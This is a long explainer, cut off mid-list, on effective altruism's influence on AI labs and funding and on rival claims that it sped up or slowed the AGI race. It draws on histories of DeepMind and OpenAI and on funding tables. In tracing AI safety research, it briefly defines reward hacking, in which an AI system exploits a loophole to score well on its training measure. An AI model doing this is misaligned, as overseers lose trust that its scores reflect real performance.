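# Effective altruism in AI companies and governments, and whether it speeds the race to artificial general intelligence

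## What effective altruism is, and how AI became one of its main causes

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun in Oxford around 2009, whose members use evidence and calculation to choose the causes, charities and careers that do the most good. It first focused on global poverty, but now gives similar priority to the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People and donors tied to the movement have helped start or steer some of the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Critics say these ties have sped up the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Others, including senior US officials, accuse the movement of trying to hold AI back.

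### From poverty to the long-term future

In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they judge most effective. Forty-one people signed the pledge in the first year. The idea was to "treat charity and ethics like a math problem", as Nolan and Forlini (2026) write in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Peter Singer had already argued in a 1972 essay that a stranger's distance makes no difference to one's duty to help. This seemed to imply that donors should compare charities by how much good each dollar does, wherever that good is done.

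The same reasoning can apply beyond poverty. A donor who ignores distance in space can ask why distance in time should matter, and many in the movement came to hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Because far more people may live in the future than are alive today, longtermists worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

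EA funders commonly choose among causes using three tests: importance (how big and severe the problem is), neglectedness (whether it already gets enough attention and money) and tractability (how likely more resources are to help). Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, lists these tests on a web page, a copy of which is kept by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

AI rated very highly on importance. If a research programme cut the chance that AI kills everyone by one hundredth of a percentage point, it would save an expected 800,000 lives among the eight billion people alive today. Longtermists also count future people, which makes the figure far larger.

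AI also looked neglected. Alexander Berger, chief executive of the funder Coefficient Giving, recalls in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that very few philanthropists took the risks from rapid AI progress seriously when the funder entered the field in 2015. The case for tractability was weaker. Berger writes that the early grants felt "highly speculative" and that the funder lacked people to support and a clear strategy. He worked on global health at the time and doubted that AI was as important or as tractable as colleagues believed.

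The doubt was reasonable, because the figure of 800,000 lives depends on a probability that nobody can measure. For a reader who thinks the programme would not change that probability, the figure is zero. Not everyone in the movement accepts the longtermist premise, either. In *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss report on a question that asked members whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good. The answers clustered at two separate points on the scale, which suggests a real division. People who reject longtermism can still fear AI for the sake of those alive today, if AGI is close. But the two views usually go together, since respondents who rated AI risk highly tended to give longtermist causes a much larger share of the movement's resources.

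### The main bodies and their neighbours

A handful of organisations recur in any account of EA and AI:

- The Centre for Effective Altruism, which Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours set up in 2011 as their umbrella body, runs conferences and community programmes. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Stewardship* describes its present task as looking after the EA community as a whole.
- 80,000 Hours, named after the length of a working life, advises people on careers that do good.
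- Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest EA-aligned funder. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who still supply most of its money.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking grants, Tallinn's priorities include efforts to restrict AI through speed limits, liability laws and off-switches.
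- The FTX Future Fund made longtermist grants in 2022 with the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had also invested in the AI company Anthropic. The fund ended when FTX went bankrupt that November. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Many people in EA also belong to the rationalist community, and outsiders often confuse the two. The rationalists gathered around LessWrong, a web forum on clear thinking, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was studying the dangers of AI years before effective altruism had a name, and much of EA's thinking about AI came from the rationalists. But being a rationalist doesn't require giving to charity, and many people who donate to malaria charities on EA advice have never read LessWrong.

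AI safety is a research field concerned with keeping AI systems under control and acting as their makers intend. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that turned their worries into five engineering problems. One of these is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its training measure by exploiting a loophole. Roytburg and Miller judge that EA has heavily influenced the field's direction.

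Effective altruism's influence on AI safety research doesn't mean that the researchers belong to the movement. The pair searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 2,874 papers that dealt with safety and not with AI ethics, a related field that studies present harms such as bias. They counted 9,634 authors whose papers in the sample were all of that kind. The count includes people who work on robustness or security and may never have thought about extinction, because their papers also matched the search keywords. Even so, it is larger than most estimates of the entire EA movement, including people who donate to malaria charities.

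### How many people, and how much money

Effective altruism has no membership list, so its size has to be estimated. The most careful estimate, from Moss (2020) in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, is old. Moss looked at groups of roughly known size and found that the survey had reached around 40% of each. For example, about 1,522 people actively used the movement's online forum, and 613 of them took the survey. Of all respondents, 926 called themselves considerably or highly engaged, which implies about 2,315 such people if the survey reached 40% of them too. Including moderately engaged people brought the estimate to about 6,500, with a 90% interval of 4,700 to 10,000.

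The movement's size has probably stayed within the same order of magnitude since then. The 2024 survey drew 2,078 responses, about 40% fewer than in 2022, which could mean that the movement shrank or only that fewer members were willing to take the survey. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) report in *CEA is growing again* that engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes rose by 20–25% in 2025 after two years of moderate decline.

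Respondents in 2024 were mostly men (68.8%), white (75%) and left-leaning (70%), with an average age of 32.4. About 35% called AI risk a top priority, and 30% said the same of global health and poverty, which had a clear lead in 2015. The most involved people lean further towards AI and the long term. When Pedersen and Moss asked respondents to divide up the movement's resources, the highly engaged gave 38.9% to longtermist causes, while everyone else gave 29.7%. This difference matters for questions about influence because highly engaged people are the ones likely to run the organisations.

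Money has moved more sharply than opinion. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, surveyed the network of more than 70 organisations that raise or direct EA-style donations, which together moved nearly $2 billion in 2025. Published figures on the AI share cover different things:

| Whose giving | What it counts | Share of total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2017–2024 | AI safety, $336 million | about 12% | Longterm Wiki, from an analysis on LessWrong |
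| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | technical AI safety research only, $157 million | about 15% | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | all AI safety grants, about $400 million | about 40% | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | all global catastrophic risks | about 50% | Moore |
| Whole network, 2025 | all global catastrophic risks | about 30% | Moore |

Moore's rows give a rough upper limit on AI funding, because they cover all global catastrophic risks, including pandemics. The technical research figure, $46 million in 2024, is a lower limit because it leaves out policy work and training. The $400 million figure, which falls between them, is an outsider's sum of public grants from two funds. It misses unpublished grants and may include some that have little to do with AI. AI probably took around two-fifths of Coefficient Giving's budget in 2025, up from roughly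 an eighth over the years before.

Projections for 2026 are less certain. The *AI safety funder bulletin* tentatively projects $1 billion in AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving, but Coefficient Giving warned in March that its AI giving might not grow dramatically this year.

Excluding Coefficient Giving, Moore estimates that only about 10% of the remaining money went to catastrophic risks of any kind, down from 20% in 2024, while about 70% went to global health. Roughly speaking, most EA money for AI comes from one couple, Moskovitz and Tuna, with a much smaller amount from Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classified 86% of that as AI funding, based on the websites of the fund's 89 grantees.

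### Three grades of "EA-aligned"

Writers on AI politics often call a person or an institute "EA-aligned" without defining the term. It can mean at least three things. A person may identify with effective altruism. A person or institute may get most of their money from EA donors. Or a person may have started out in EA organisations, through a fellowship, a training course or a first job, whatever they call themselves now.

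Counting only people who call themselves effective altruists gives the smallest numbers. Moss estimates a few thousand worldwide, of whom perhaps 500 worked at EA organisations in 2019. This method also depends on people being candid, and after the FTX collapse, those with public careers had good reason to drop the label while keeping the beliefs.

Counting organisations by their funding gives a far higher number, with some odd results. Coefficient Giving was the earliest major funder of the American campaign to build more housing, so a group lobbying for apartment blocks in California could count as EA-aligned. Funders are also hard to classify. One reader of *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), a tally of grants by cause, objected that being "an EA funder" is not a yes-or-no matter, since many kinds of foundations support charities that EA also favours. Schmidt Sciences, the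 foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, funds both AI safety research and work that speeds up AI capabilities.

The count rises again if it includes people who came through training programmes. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, which prepares people for careers in AI safety. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving says alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes.

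An engineer who finished MATS and joined a company's safety team may have no interest in effective altruism. A count by identity would exclude this engineer, while a count by background would include them. A count by funding would depend on whether a stipend from years ago still matters once the company pays the salary. Two people could therefore report that the same safety team has almost no effective altruists or that EA built half of it, and both could have their facts right. Background is also the weakest evidence of control, because where someone learned the subject is a poor guide to whose wishes they follow now.

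### Race and acceleration

A race is competition in which developers or states move faster, or take less care, because they fear that others will get there first. A company that cuts its testing short because a rival is about to launch is racing in this sense, but one that releases a model early because its researchers had a good idea is only competing.

Acceleration means that a given AI capability arrives earlier than it would have without the influence in question. If the capability arrives at time T and would otherwise have arrived at time T′, the acceleration is T′ − T, and a negative value is a delay. T is on record, but T′ has to be estimated because it is the date in a world without a particular person, grant or company. Suppose a donor funds a laboratory that would otherwise have found the same money a year later. The laboratory gains at most a year, and if a rival would have reached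 the capability first in either case, the date at which the world gets it may not change.

People who say that EA "sped up the race" may mean that artificial general intelligence will arrive earlier, that more companies are competing, or that companies take less care. Any of these can happen without the others. When staff leave one AI company to found another, there is one more competitor, but the old company may slow down without them. When a company cuts safety testing from three months to one, it releases the model two months sooner and with less care, but the capability already existed in the laboratory. A new competitor with strict tests could shame its rivals into taking more care by copying those tests, or it could frighten them into hurrying.

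## The claim that effective altruism drives the race, in its different versions

People who blame effective altruism for the AI race disagree about how it happened. Some point to its donors, some to a wider set of beliefs, and others to its warnings about advanced AI, which may have encouraged people to build it. Evidence for one of these accounts does little to support the others.

### Money and the research agenda

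The computer scientist Timnit Gebru studies bias in AI systems and founded the research institute DAIR. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, wrote in Wired shortly after FTX collapsed that the ideology was now driving AI research and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety. The argument has four steps:

1. Donors who see AGI as the greatest danger, or the greatest prize, pay for research on it and for recruiting people to do it.
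2. Researchers follow the money, so the field turns towards general-purpose systems and away from narrower tools.
3. Companies compete to build and release those systems.
4. The systems harm people now, and the word "safety" shields the companies from blame.

Gebru filled in some of these steps in a public conversation with the philosopher Émile Torres, published by Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Gebru said that ten years earlier, AI researchers could ignore the people who talked about superintelligence, and many laughed at them. Since then, those people had become central to the field's funding, and researchers could no longer avoid them. As examples of the harms, Gebru pointed to artists whose work companies used as training data and to Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's output. One worker said he had lost his family because of five months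 of this work.

The first step is well documented, since EA donors have paid for AI safety research and training. The harms in the last step are real whether or not effective altruists contributed to them. The second step is weak because Gebru's claim is about the whole field of AI research. Roytburg and Miller judged that EA had heavily influenced the direction of AI safety, but safety is a small part of that field. Small sums can change a field's direction if they come early, when there are few other funders. To show that this happened, Gebru would need examples of researchers or laboratories that changed direction because of the money.

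Gebru's time at Google is a counterexample to the claim. Google was already building large language models when she left, and it didn't need money from effective altruists to do so. She says that Google fired her over her concerns about language models, while Google said that she had resigned.

One reply from inside the movement disputed a different step in the argument. Some major investors in AI companies have also paid for safety research, and the reply took Gebru to be inferring that the research serves their profits. That doesn't follow, because an investor can fund research that makes a product look safer or research that gives regulators a reason to ban it, and only the content of the research shows which. But the reply granted that Gebru's concerns about workers and the environment deserved attention in their own right.

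AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, argues in a 2025 position paper that extreme hopes and extreme fears about AGI both draw debate away from questions of responsibility. If this is right, governments may regulate AI badly and companies may take less care, but it doesn't follow that AGI will come any sooner.

### A family of beliefs

Gebru and Torres later asked why so many companies had chosen AGI as their goal in the first place. Torres, a former longtermist, gave an early answer in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, and the two set out the full argument in a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. They blame a cluster of overlapping ideologies, which they call TESCREAL:

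- transhumanism, the use of technology to enhance human beings radically
- extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement
- singularitarianism, the expectation that a machine will improve itself until it far surpasses people
- cosmism, which looks forward to settling space and re-engineering the universe
- rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres hold that the ideologies share members and donors, and that they descend through transhumanism from twentieth-century eugenics. On this account, all of them include the belief that AGI will bring either paradise or doom. Believers who hope for paradise have a reason to build AGI, and so do believers who fear doom, if somebody careless would otherwise build it first. The beliefs can therefore drive the race even though many people who work on AGI don't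 hold them.

Gebru describes the result as a cycle. Google bought DeepMind, and worried people founded OpenAI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and worried people called for a pause. Others, who thought OpenAI was not committed enough to EA ideas, left to found Anthropic. Gebru also points to Elon Musk, who signed the pause letter of March 2023 while setting up a competitor, xAI. She says he announced xAI the day after signing, but he had registered it earlier that month and launched it in July.

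Musk's case also shows how hard it is to separate the ideology's influence from other motives. Gebru says that Musk predicts an apocalypse whenever he feels he can't control a company working on AGI. A rich man could want control of an important technology without holding the ideology.

Still, the theory explains why DeepMind's founders made AGI their aim in 2010, when there was no product to sell and most researchers thought the idea eccentric. Commercial motives explain that choice poorly, though they explain the large investments that came later much better.

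The paper's other main complaint is that a system meant to do anything is "unscoped", meaning that nobody can write down what it should and should not do, so nobody can design tests that cover its uses. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page introducing the paper, adds that companies use the language of safety and of "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. This could be true even if the ideologies had no effect on the speed of the race.

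The best-known rebuttal is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share unspoken premises, such as that AI will be among the most important technologies for the future, but argues that it is a mistake to treat shared premises as shared beliefs. Republicans and Democrats both assume that citizens should choose their leaders by voting, which a medieval peasant would find striking, but you can't tell from this which of them will cut taxes. Gebru and Torres's bundle includes both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that people who delay it have blood on their hands.

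Torres answers that the two camps have nearly identical visions of the distant future. But a race depends on what people do in the next few years, and the camps are opposed on that. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so is closer to Yudkowsky on policy than Andreessen is.

The dates also make it harder to blame effective altruism in particular. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres traces the movement to the early 1990s and says it became enormously influential in Silicon Valley from about 2015. Effective altruism began around 2009 and took up AI as a major cause some years later. Even if Gebru and Torres are entirely right that the bundle produced the race, most of the credit or blame might belong to the transhumanists and rationalists who were there first. Gebru and Torres's evidence consists of leading figures' writings, reporting on financial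 ties and histories of eugenics. It can establish who knew and paid whom, but not how long AGI would have taken without these people.

### Warnings that attract builders

Critics closer to the movement make a simpler argument that doesn't depend on eugenics or a shared utopia. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that people who warned about AI caused what they feared. ("Doomer" is an often hostile nickname for people who expect AI to cause human extinction.) The people giving these warnings had to persuade others that superintelligent AI was achievable and would be supremely powerful. An ambitious founder or investor could accept both points and ignore the advice to be careful.

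On his account, donors worried about AI then funded the early laboratories, in OpenAI's case in return for a board seat, and employees who lost faith in one company founded another. From 2015 the leaders of AI laboratories spoke and recruited at EA Global, the movement's main conference, with the full support of EA leaders. He says this became contentious in 2022, when prominent doomers began to criticise the laboratories in public, but never fully stopped. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) also alleges that those who warn of extinction are among the industry's biggest champions.

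Landau-Taylor also says that people foresaw this. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whether a campaign to raise awareness might inspire people to speed up the research. Both knew the argument and agreed that it was entirely plausible. He recalls that neither tried to show that the benefits would outweigh the risk. He was wrong in one respect, because he had imagined a contest with foreign projects rather than competition for profit between American companies.

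The story is his own recollection. If true, it would mean that some of the people who raised the alarm knew it might backfire, though it wouldn't show that the alarm did backfire. A founder who says that Yudkowsky's essays inspired him may be reporting a cause, or may be choosing a flattering reason for something he meant to do anyway. One way to tell which is to look at what the founders were working on, and who was offering them money, before they met these ideas.

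People inside the movement concede a fair amount of the history in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. The essay drew a long discussion on LessWrong, where Ben Pace, who posted it, strongly disagreed with many parts but called it the best sociological account he had seen of the past decade's efforts to reduce the risk. One commenter had avoided posting about AI for years for fear of speeding the race, and wrote that "at least I didn't help OpenAI happen". In a separate thread of the same name on the EA Forum, a commenter blamed part of the outcome on poor decisions by safety leaders, including the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as head of OpenAI.

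They concede less about what comes next. Landau-Taylor predicts that governments will react as the entrepreneurs did. Once officials believe that AI is the key to the future, he writes, they will fund it for military purposes, and the same researchers will go to work in military laboratories. Several people on the LessWrong thread doubted this:

- One said that most EA-linked policy groups aren't trying to pause AI. They want transparency, more safety research, groundwork for international agreements and slower progress in China.
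- Another put spending on AI safety at $0.1 billion a year and spending on AI capabilities at $200 billion. A government that began to care about both could multiply the first many times over, but would find it hard even to double the second.

The spending argument assumes that officials would care about safety as well as power, which Landau-Taylor denies. The list of policy aims also supports both sides. A policy meant to slow China could persuade Chinese leaders that they are in a race, and could speed up American companies if Washington clears obstacles for them as part of the same effort.

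Landau-Taylor doesn't expect superintelligence soon. Dan Hendrycks does fear AI, and the Center for AI Safety, which he directs, is on Landau-Taylor's list of doomer lobbyists. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Hendrycks argues that a large fraction of the people developing AI are utilitarians or lean that way. Utilitarians want to maximise total wellbeing, the sum of pleasure minus suffering across all sentient beings. If enormous numbers of machines could be blissful, a universe full of them might contain more wellbeing than one full of people, and someone who believed this might accept a serious risk of human extinction to bring it about.

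The argument can't rely on utilitarianism alone to explain why anyone would hurry. Suppose that civilisation could last a hundred million years. A ten-year delay would then lose one ten-millionth of the future, while cutting the chance of losing everything by one percentage point would save, on average, a hundredth of it. A utilitarian who thinks that delay would make the outcome noticeably safer should therefore favour waiting. The calculation changes for someone who thinks that happy machines would be a good replacement for humanity, because human extinction would no longer count as losing everything. Hendrycks therefore has to show that people in the companies hold this stronger view, and that it affects when they build and release models.

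Effective altruists were divided over the article. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post on the EA Forum, called it excellent and well informed, and warned that effective altruists had to be ready to answer it. A commenter objected that Hendrycks treats impartial utilitarianism as wrong merely because it can lead to a conclusion he dislikes, and pointed out that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. This objection may be good philosophy, but it doesn't address how many AI developers think this way.

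The latest complaint comes from Williams (2026), who argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists are now too entangled with AI companies, and too willing to let machines inherit the future, to lead the opposition to them. Williams wants humanists to lead it instead. This is a weaker charge than starting the race, and it could be true even if the AI industry influenced effective altruism more than the reverse. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its stock-market listing to bring the movement billions of dollars. If that happens, the donors' fortunes will depend on an AI company's success. Close ties in 2026 may therefore be a result of AI money, which makes them poor evidence of how effective altruism affected AI in 2015.

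### Would the race have happened anyway?

Profit is the obvious rival explanation. The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in a new book that the AGI race could be stopped and that business interests stand in the way. The AI researcher David Krueger listed more motives in testimony to Canada's parliament, published by openparliament.ca. He said that developers think somebody else will build AGI if they don't, that they want to make a great deal of money, and that some of them want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution. Only the last motive is an ideology of the kind Torres and Hendrycks describe. The fear that somebody else will build AGI first keeps a race going regardless of what started it.

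Even if profit sustains the whole race today, it could be a poor explanation of how the race began, because investors in 2010 could not see what AI companies would earn by 2026. Much of the dispute depends on when commercial money would have arrived without EA and rationalist donors, which none of these critics tries to estimate. If ordinary investors would have backed AGI within a year or two of those donors, the early money sped up the field very little. If they would have waited for a working chatbot, it could have sped up the field by years.

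Many effective altruists want to slow AI down. This is a weaker defence than it seems against Landau-Taylor, who argues that people can speed up a technology while trying to restrain it. It is a stronger defence against Hendrycks, whose claim is about what developers want.

### The opposite accusation

Other critics think effective altruism is holding AI back. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026), an executive at the software company Palantir, calls it the "unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and says its followers want to restrict Americans' access to AI. Sankar compares them to Lenin's vanguard, a small group who claim special insight into the future and the right to make everyone else comply. Forlini reports that the Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom". Critics of the administration call the attack a distraction from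 growing public concern about AI.

The two accusations can both be true, though they look contradictory, if they concern different people. An engineer who joins an AI company to make it safer may help it ship a better model, while someone else from the same student group writes a bill to regulate it.

They can also be true of different periods. Suppose that early donations brought a capability forward by twelve months and later regulation delayed it by four. Each side could accurately document the effect it describes, and the capability would arrive eight months early.

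Rapid progress also doesn't guarantee public access, since a company could develop a powerful model quickly and then refuse to release it. That would give Sankar grounds to complain about restricted access and Landau-Taylor grounds to complain that the model existed at all.

Both accusations could also be badly exaggerated. Critics on both sides assume that a movement of a few thousand committed people has changed the course of an industry worth trillions of dollars, and they have reason to make their opponent sound powerful.

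### The routes from effective altruism to a faster race

For effective altruism to have sped up the race, its influence must have travelled by at least one of these routes:

- Ideas and first money. Warnings about AI led founders to aim for AGI, or donors gave them money that others would have supplied later or not at all. Effective altruists, and not only rationalists or transhumanists, must have played a part.
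- Staff. Career advice, conferences and training programmes sent AI companies capable people whom they could not easily have replaced, and whose work advanced the models.
- Research. Work intended to make AI safer also made it more useful, so that companies could sell it sooner and invest more in the next model.
- Competition. Companies founded in the name of safety made their rivals hurry, and this outweighed any care that the rivals copied from them.
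- Government policy. Advisers persuaded officials that AI would decide the balance of power, and governments responded by backing their own developers more than they restrained them.

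## The start of DeepMind and OpenAI, and the effective altruists on OpenAI's board

DeepMind and OpenAI both began among people who had heard warnings that AI might destroy humanity. The warnings and the first money reached DeepMind through rationalists, when effective altruism was about a year old. Fifteen months after OpenAI began, effective altruist donors gave it a large grant that came with a seat on its board.

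### DeepMind's first investors

In 2010 three men in Britain wanted to build AGI: Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had designed video games; Shane Legg, who had popularised the term; and Mustafa Suleyman. Few investors cared about AI. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. In *Book Review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, millicosm recounts that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the summit. Yudkowsky then introduced the pair to the investor Peter Thiel.

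Thiel donated to Yudkowsky's institute. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, knew that Thiel loved the game and spent a year preparing for their meeting. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) and became DeepMind's first major investor, according to *Ego, fear and money* (2023), a New York Times history of the early AI companies by Metz, Weise and colleagues.

Yudkowsky won Jaan Tallinn over in March 2009, during a four-hour meeting at a San Francisco airport restaurant. Tallinn has said that he missed DeepMind's first funding round, but his fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. He also sat on DeepMind's board, and SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a conference biography, lists him as a former "investor director".

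Tallinn said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) that his aim as an investor was to "displace money that doesn't care". An investment does this only if the company would otherwise have taken the same sum from someone else. But DeepMind was soon short of money, so Tallinn's investment probably helped keep the company going more than it displaced careless investors. He now thinks the strategy failed.

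Elon Musk's investment in DeepMind is the clearest case of a warning that led to funding, and the warning came from Hassabis, who was also selling the shares. Musk told Hassabis around 2012 that he planned to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk hadn't thought of this, and he soon invested so that he could be closer to the technology.

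By late 2012 Thiel had decided against investing more. *Book review*, a LessWrong post summarising Mallaby's history, attributes this to DeepMind having become too expensive and AI too mainstream. Hassabis was spending half his time looking for money in California, and hated it. Meanwhile the price of talent was soaring. In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto published a neural network that recognised objects with surprising accuracy, and then auctioned themselves. DeepMind dropped out early, Microsoft quit twice, and Google beat the Chinese company Baidu with a bid of $44 million.

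Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $650 million. Musk had also tried to buy it, and Facebook offered the founders more money. The founders had insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Metz and colleagues report that Facebook refused those conditions. Mallaby writes instead that Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

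The oversight board held its first meeting at Musk's rocket company SpaceX in August 2015. millicosm calls the plan a complete failure because the committee no longer exists and DeepMind now sells military technology to the government. The founders sincerely wanted their conditions met and put them ahead of a higher price, but they had little means of enforcing them after the sale.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

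Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the warnings a respectable form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine far cleverer than people might pursue a badly chosen goal, and that people might be unable to stop it. Musk recommended the book on Twitter that summer. Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, praised it on his blog early in 2015. Both men met Bostrom at least once that year, according to a commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of court documents on LessWrong.

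In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people who feared that AI could cause human extinction. Many attendees signed an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI safe and beneficial. Musk attended and then gave $10 million for grants to researchers doing this work, and Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million. No company came directly out of the conference, but Musk was funding OpenAI by the end of the year.

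Altman proposed what became OpenAI in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015. He wrote that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, with a nonprofit structure so that the technology would belong to the world. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message.

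This is racing in the sense defined earlier, since Altman wanted to act before somebody else got there first. But he was also trying to win over a rich man who had publicly worried about AI, so the email may have been partly a sales pitch. Altman could be flippant about the danger. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism*, an EA Forum post, quotes his prediction, a few months before OpenAI began, that AI would probably destroy the world but that people would build "great companies" first.

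Musk also had personal reasons. At his birthday party that July, he argued with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, about whether machines might replace humanity. Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans. Musk had also lost his influence over DeepMind when Google bought it. Metz and colleagues conclude that Musk built his own laboratory because he thought Page was wrong about AI and because he was angry about DeepMind.

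Altman and Musk did not turn to effective altruists for OpenAI's first funding. In October 2015 Altman asked Musk to commit $100 million, hoped to sign up Bill Gates, and doubted that Zuckerberg would give because Facebook had its own lab, according to The Verge's list of trial exhibits. Musk thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that he wanted to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others didn't give. OpenAI opened that December as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges.

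Many of these emails became public because Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit mission. Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original purpose. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that Musk wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it and pass that control to his children.

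The court didn't settle which account is true. In May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The jurors did not rule on the merits, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyers reserved the right to appeal.

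The emails are better evidence of motives than the testimony, because their writers were still planning the laboratory, before the dispute over $150 billion. The emails support the view that fear of Google helped to start OpenAI. Much of that fear was about who would control AI, whereas Bostrom worried that nobody would control it.

### Which of them were effective altruists

| Person | Part in the story | Tie to effective altruism |
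|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel | Rationalist, active before EA began |
| Peter Thiel | DeepMind's first major investor | Donor to Yudkowsky's institute, now hostile to EA |
| Jaan Tallinn | Later investor in DeepMind and director | EA-aligned by belief, and a major funder of AI safety |
| Demis Hassabis | Co-founder of DeepMind | Heard the same warnings |
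| Elon Musk | Investor in DeepMind, early donor to OpenAI | Read the same warnings |
| Sam Altman | Co-founder of OpenAI | Read the same warnings |
| Dario Amodei | Early researcher at OpenAI | Ties to the EA community and adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Holden Karnofsky | OpenAI director, 2017–2021 | Head of the largest EA-aligned funder |
| Tasha McCauley | OpenAI director, 2018–2023 | Trustee of an EA charity |
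| Helen Toner | OpenAI director, 2021–2023 | Former employee of Open Philanthropy |

It would be odd to count Thiel's £1.4 million as EA money, because he is extremely hostile to EA. *EA as Antichrist*, an EA Forum post on his religious views, quotes him as saying that the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great philanthropist and "an effective altruist".

Metz and colleagues describe Yudkowsky's followers as people who called themselves rationalists "or, in later years, effective altruists". If the two communities are the same, effective altruism helped to start DeepMind, but if they are separate, its only part was Tallinn's 1%. Treating them as separate fits the dates better, because effective altruism had not yet made AI a major cause in 2010. Bostrom's influence is harder to classify. He was close to the movement's founders in Oxford, and many effective altruists came to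 AI through his book, but Musk and Altman could read it without being interested in the movement.

### The grant of $30 million

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the money was not an investment. The grant gave Open Philanthropy no stake in OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026.

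Open Philanthropy got a seat on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky, its executive director, took the seat and shared responsibility for overseeing safety and governance with one other member. He planned to visit about once a week. He would argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and on the policy problems that advanced AI might cause, and would encourage basic research.

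Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. It reasoned as follows:

1. A few companies were trying to build transformative AI, and had the talent to advance the field. These companies would shape how researchers and governments dealt with the risks.
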